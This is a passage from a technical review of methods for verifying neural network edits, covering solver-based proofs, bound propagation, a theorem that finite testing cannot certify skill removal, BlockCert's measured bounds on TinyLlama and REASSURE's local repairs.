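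For networks built from piecewise linear parts, a verifier can translate the weights and the claim into equations and pass them to a solver, which either finds an input that violates the claim or proves that none exists. This method is exact, but it slows down very quickly as the model and its inputs grow. It worked for a transformer eight numbers wide with inputs of six tokens, but exceeded the time limit for one 16 wide with two attention heads and inputs of eight tokens.

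The solver can't handle the softmax and normalization steps of a standard transformer, so for these models the method computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on each layer's values and passes them through the network. The bounds may be too loose to prove a true claim, but they never prove a false one. On a two-layer transformer of width 64, they proved that removal holds for any embedding noise up to 0.0091, and that the two preservation claims hold up to 0.0079 and 0.0098. Deliberate attacks first broke the claims at 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1, so each true limit lies between the proven value and the value at which an attack first succeeded.

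These regions are much smaller than the distance between texts. Replacing one token with its nearest alternative moves the embedding by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius, so the certified region around a prompt contains no other prompt. The exact proofs are more useful here because they cover every token sequence the tiny transformer can receive, as well as the noise around each one.

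Their notion of preservation is also weaker than the strict requirement. In the eight-wide transformer, skill B's decisions stayed the same throughout the certified region after the edit, but the noise it could tolerate fell from 0.034 to 0.013. A proof closer to the strict requirement would use the solver to search for an input on which the unedited and edited networks' outputs differ. Uddin and colleagues already use two copies of the edited network to prove that an output ignores a forbidden part of the input, so this seems a natural extension.

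If the neurons that an edit changes have no connection to B's output, that output stays exactly the same on every input, including inputs that were never tested. This holds for some one-layer networks. It would rarely hold for a language model, because the output of a middle layer can influence the probability of every token.

### Why finite testing cannot prove removal

Uddin and colleagues also prove that if a tester sees only the network's outputs, no finite deterministic test can certify that an edit removed a skill. This holds even if the tester chooses each input based on earlier outputs.

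The proof builds a network that defeats the test. Any finite set of test points leaves a gap between two neighboring values of the first input. Let the gap contain the interval from *c* − *w* to *c* + *w*, and write ρ(*z*) for the larger of *z* and zero. Three neurons can then produce a "tent":

$$\text{tent}(x) = \beta\,\bigl[\rho(x - c + w) - 2\rho(x - c) + \rho(x - c - w)\bigr]$$

The tent is zero outside the interval and rises to a peak of β*w* at *c*. For example, suppose the test uses the values 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. With *c* = 0.55, *w* = 0.01 and β = 1,000, the tent is zero at all eleven values but reaches 10 at 0.55. Adding it to the output of a network that has lost the skill leaves every test result unchanged, but the skill survives between the test points.

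In a demonstration, an edited network passed tests on a grid of 40,401 points and 300 random inputs, but the solver then found an input on which the skill still worked. Ordinary training also produced such cases. Of 160 networks with four or five inputs, three passed a full grid and 1,000 random tests although the skill still worked somewhere in the input space. Two million more random points missed these regions, so by the rule of three they occupy at most 1.5 millionths of the space.

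Passing random tests is evidence that the removed behavior survives on at most a small share of inputs, so Uddin and colleagues go too far when they write that "passing a test suite is not evidence of removal". Whether that small share matters depends on who might look for it. An attacker will search for a dangerous skill that an edit was supposed to remove, but people who ask ordinary questions will rarely come across a damaged answer confined to a millionth of the input space.

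### From removal to preservation

The theorem concerns removal, and specificity is about preservation. What follows is an inference from the construction, not a result in the paper.

Suppose an unedited network contains both a tent and an upside-down copy that cancels it on every input. If the edit switches off the upright tent along with its intended target, the upside-down tent remains and lowers B's output by up to 10 between 0.54 and 0.56. None of the eleven tests falls in that gap, so they give the same results for B before and after the edit. For any finite set of points a deterministic tester uses, some network like this would pass despite the damage. So for networks of this kind, finite deterministic testing can't prove preservation over a continuous region either.

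The argument only partly applies to text. Between any two points on a line there are always others, but there are only finitely many texts of a given length. Someone could in principle test them all, though in practice there are far too many. As long as one text remains untested, an edited model could differ from the original on that text alone. For example, a memory-based editor could store an entry with a radius so small that it changes the answer to only one prompt.

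The theorem also doesn't show that real edits have such pockets, because the network in the proof is chosen after the tests are fixed. A ROME edit, by contrast, changes one layer's output along a single direction by an amount that can be calculated algebraically, and the theorem gives no reason to expect a pocket there.

The theorem doesn't cover two kinds of evidence, random tests and inspection of the model. Random tests can support a claim that leaks are rare, though they can't prove that there are none. Someone who can inspect the model may not need tests at all. With a gated editor, for example, the only uncertainty is which texts open the gate, and Sutton and colleagues' limit on false openings is also a claim that they are rare.

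### BlockCert's bounds on a finite set of prompts

A certificate can also consist of measurements that anyone can repeat. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) records how closely a copy of a transformer's layers reproduces the original on a fixed set of prompts, and includes digital fingerprints of all the files so that others can check the numbers. Andric also applies the method to an edit of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The edit scaled the main component of one layer down to 33% of its strength to make the model refuse harmful requests more often. The edited model refused three of twelve harmful requests, up from none, and still answered all twelve harmless ones.

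On the recorded prompts, the edit changed the output of its own layer by at most about 4.3 and the model's final hidden state by at most about 42. The strict requirement concerns how far the edit moved the model, which these bounds measure and a proof that a skill still works does not. But the bounds cover only those prompts, and Andric writes that his certificates "say nothing about unseen inputs".

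He does prove a theorem that would extend such measurements to all inputs. If the copy of layer *i* differs from the original by at most $\varepsilon_i$ on every input, and layer *j* can magnify a difference by a factor of at most $L_j$, then the outputs of the two models differ by at most

$$\sum_i \varepsilon_i \prod_{j > i} L_j$$

Andric's estimates of $L_j$ for TinyLlama range from 160,000 to 600,000. Six layers follow the edited one. Even if each had the lowest factor, 160,000, a change of 4.3 could grow to about 7 × 10³¹, whereas he measured a change of 42. The theorem also needs the limits $\varepsilon_i$ to hold for every input, but he measured them only on his prompts, so he describes his global guarantee as conditional.

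### REASSURE's repairs inside one linear region

*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) introduced REASSURE, an older method that guarantees the absence of leaks for a simpler kind of network. It repairs networks whose only nonlinear step is ρ, the function in the tent. Such a network divides its input space into regions with flat boundaries and computes a linear formula plus a constant inside each.

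REASSURE finds the region that contains a faulty input and adds a small patch network that corrects the output there. In one example, a network's output should lie between 0 and 2, but for the input (0.9, 0.9) it is 2.6. In the faulty region, the patch subtracts half the sum of the two inputs, which lowers this output to 1.7. A second component, which equals 1 inside the region and falls steeply to zero outside it, switches the patch off beyond the boundary.

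Fu and Li prove that if the fall is steep enough, the output stays exactly the same in every region that doesn't touch the repaired one. In a region that does touch it, the output may change slightly near the border, but if the region met the specification before the repair, it still does afterward. Repairing 100 mistakes in a network that recognizes handwritten digits raised its accuracy from 98.0% to 99.0%. Fine-tuning the network on the same 100 mistakes reduced its accuracy to 81.9%.

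The guarantee doesn't extend to standard language models, because softmax and normalization are not piecewise linear. The regions also match facts poorly, because a repair covers one region, while the scope of the Louvre edit includes paraphrases with quite different wording that would probably fall in many regions.

For a larger image classifier with about 60 million parameters, Fu and Li attached the patch to a late layer instead of the input. The average change on other images was still small, but accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3% after 50 repairs. The proof then covers regions of that layer's activations rather than regions of images, so a user can't learn from it which images are safe. Editors that place a gate in the middle of a language model, such as GRACE, have the same limitation. Their distance rule determines exactly which activations trigger a stored edit, but not which texts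 produce those activations.
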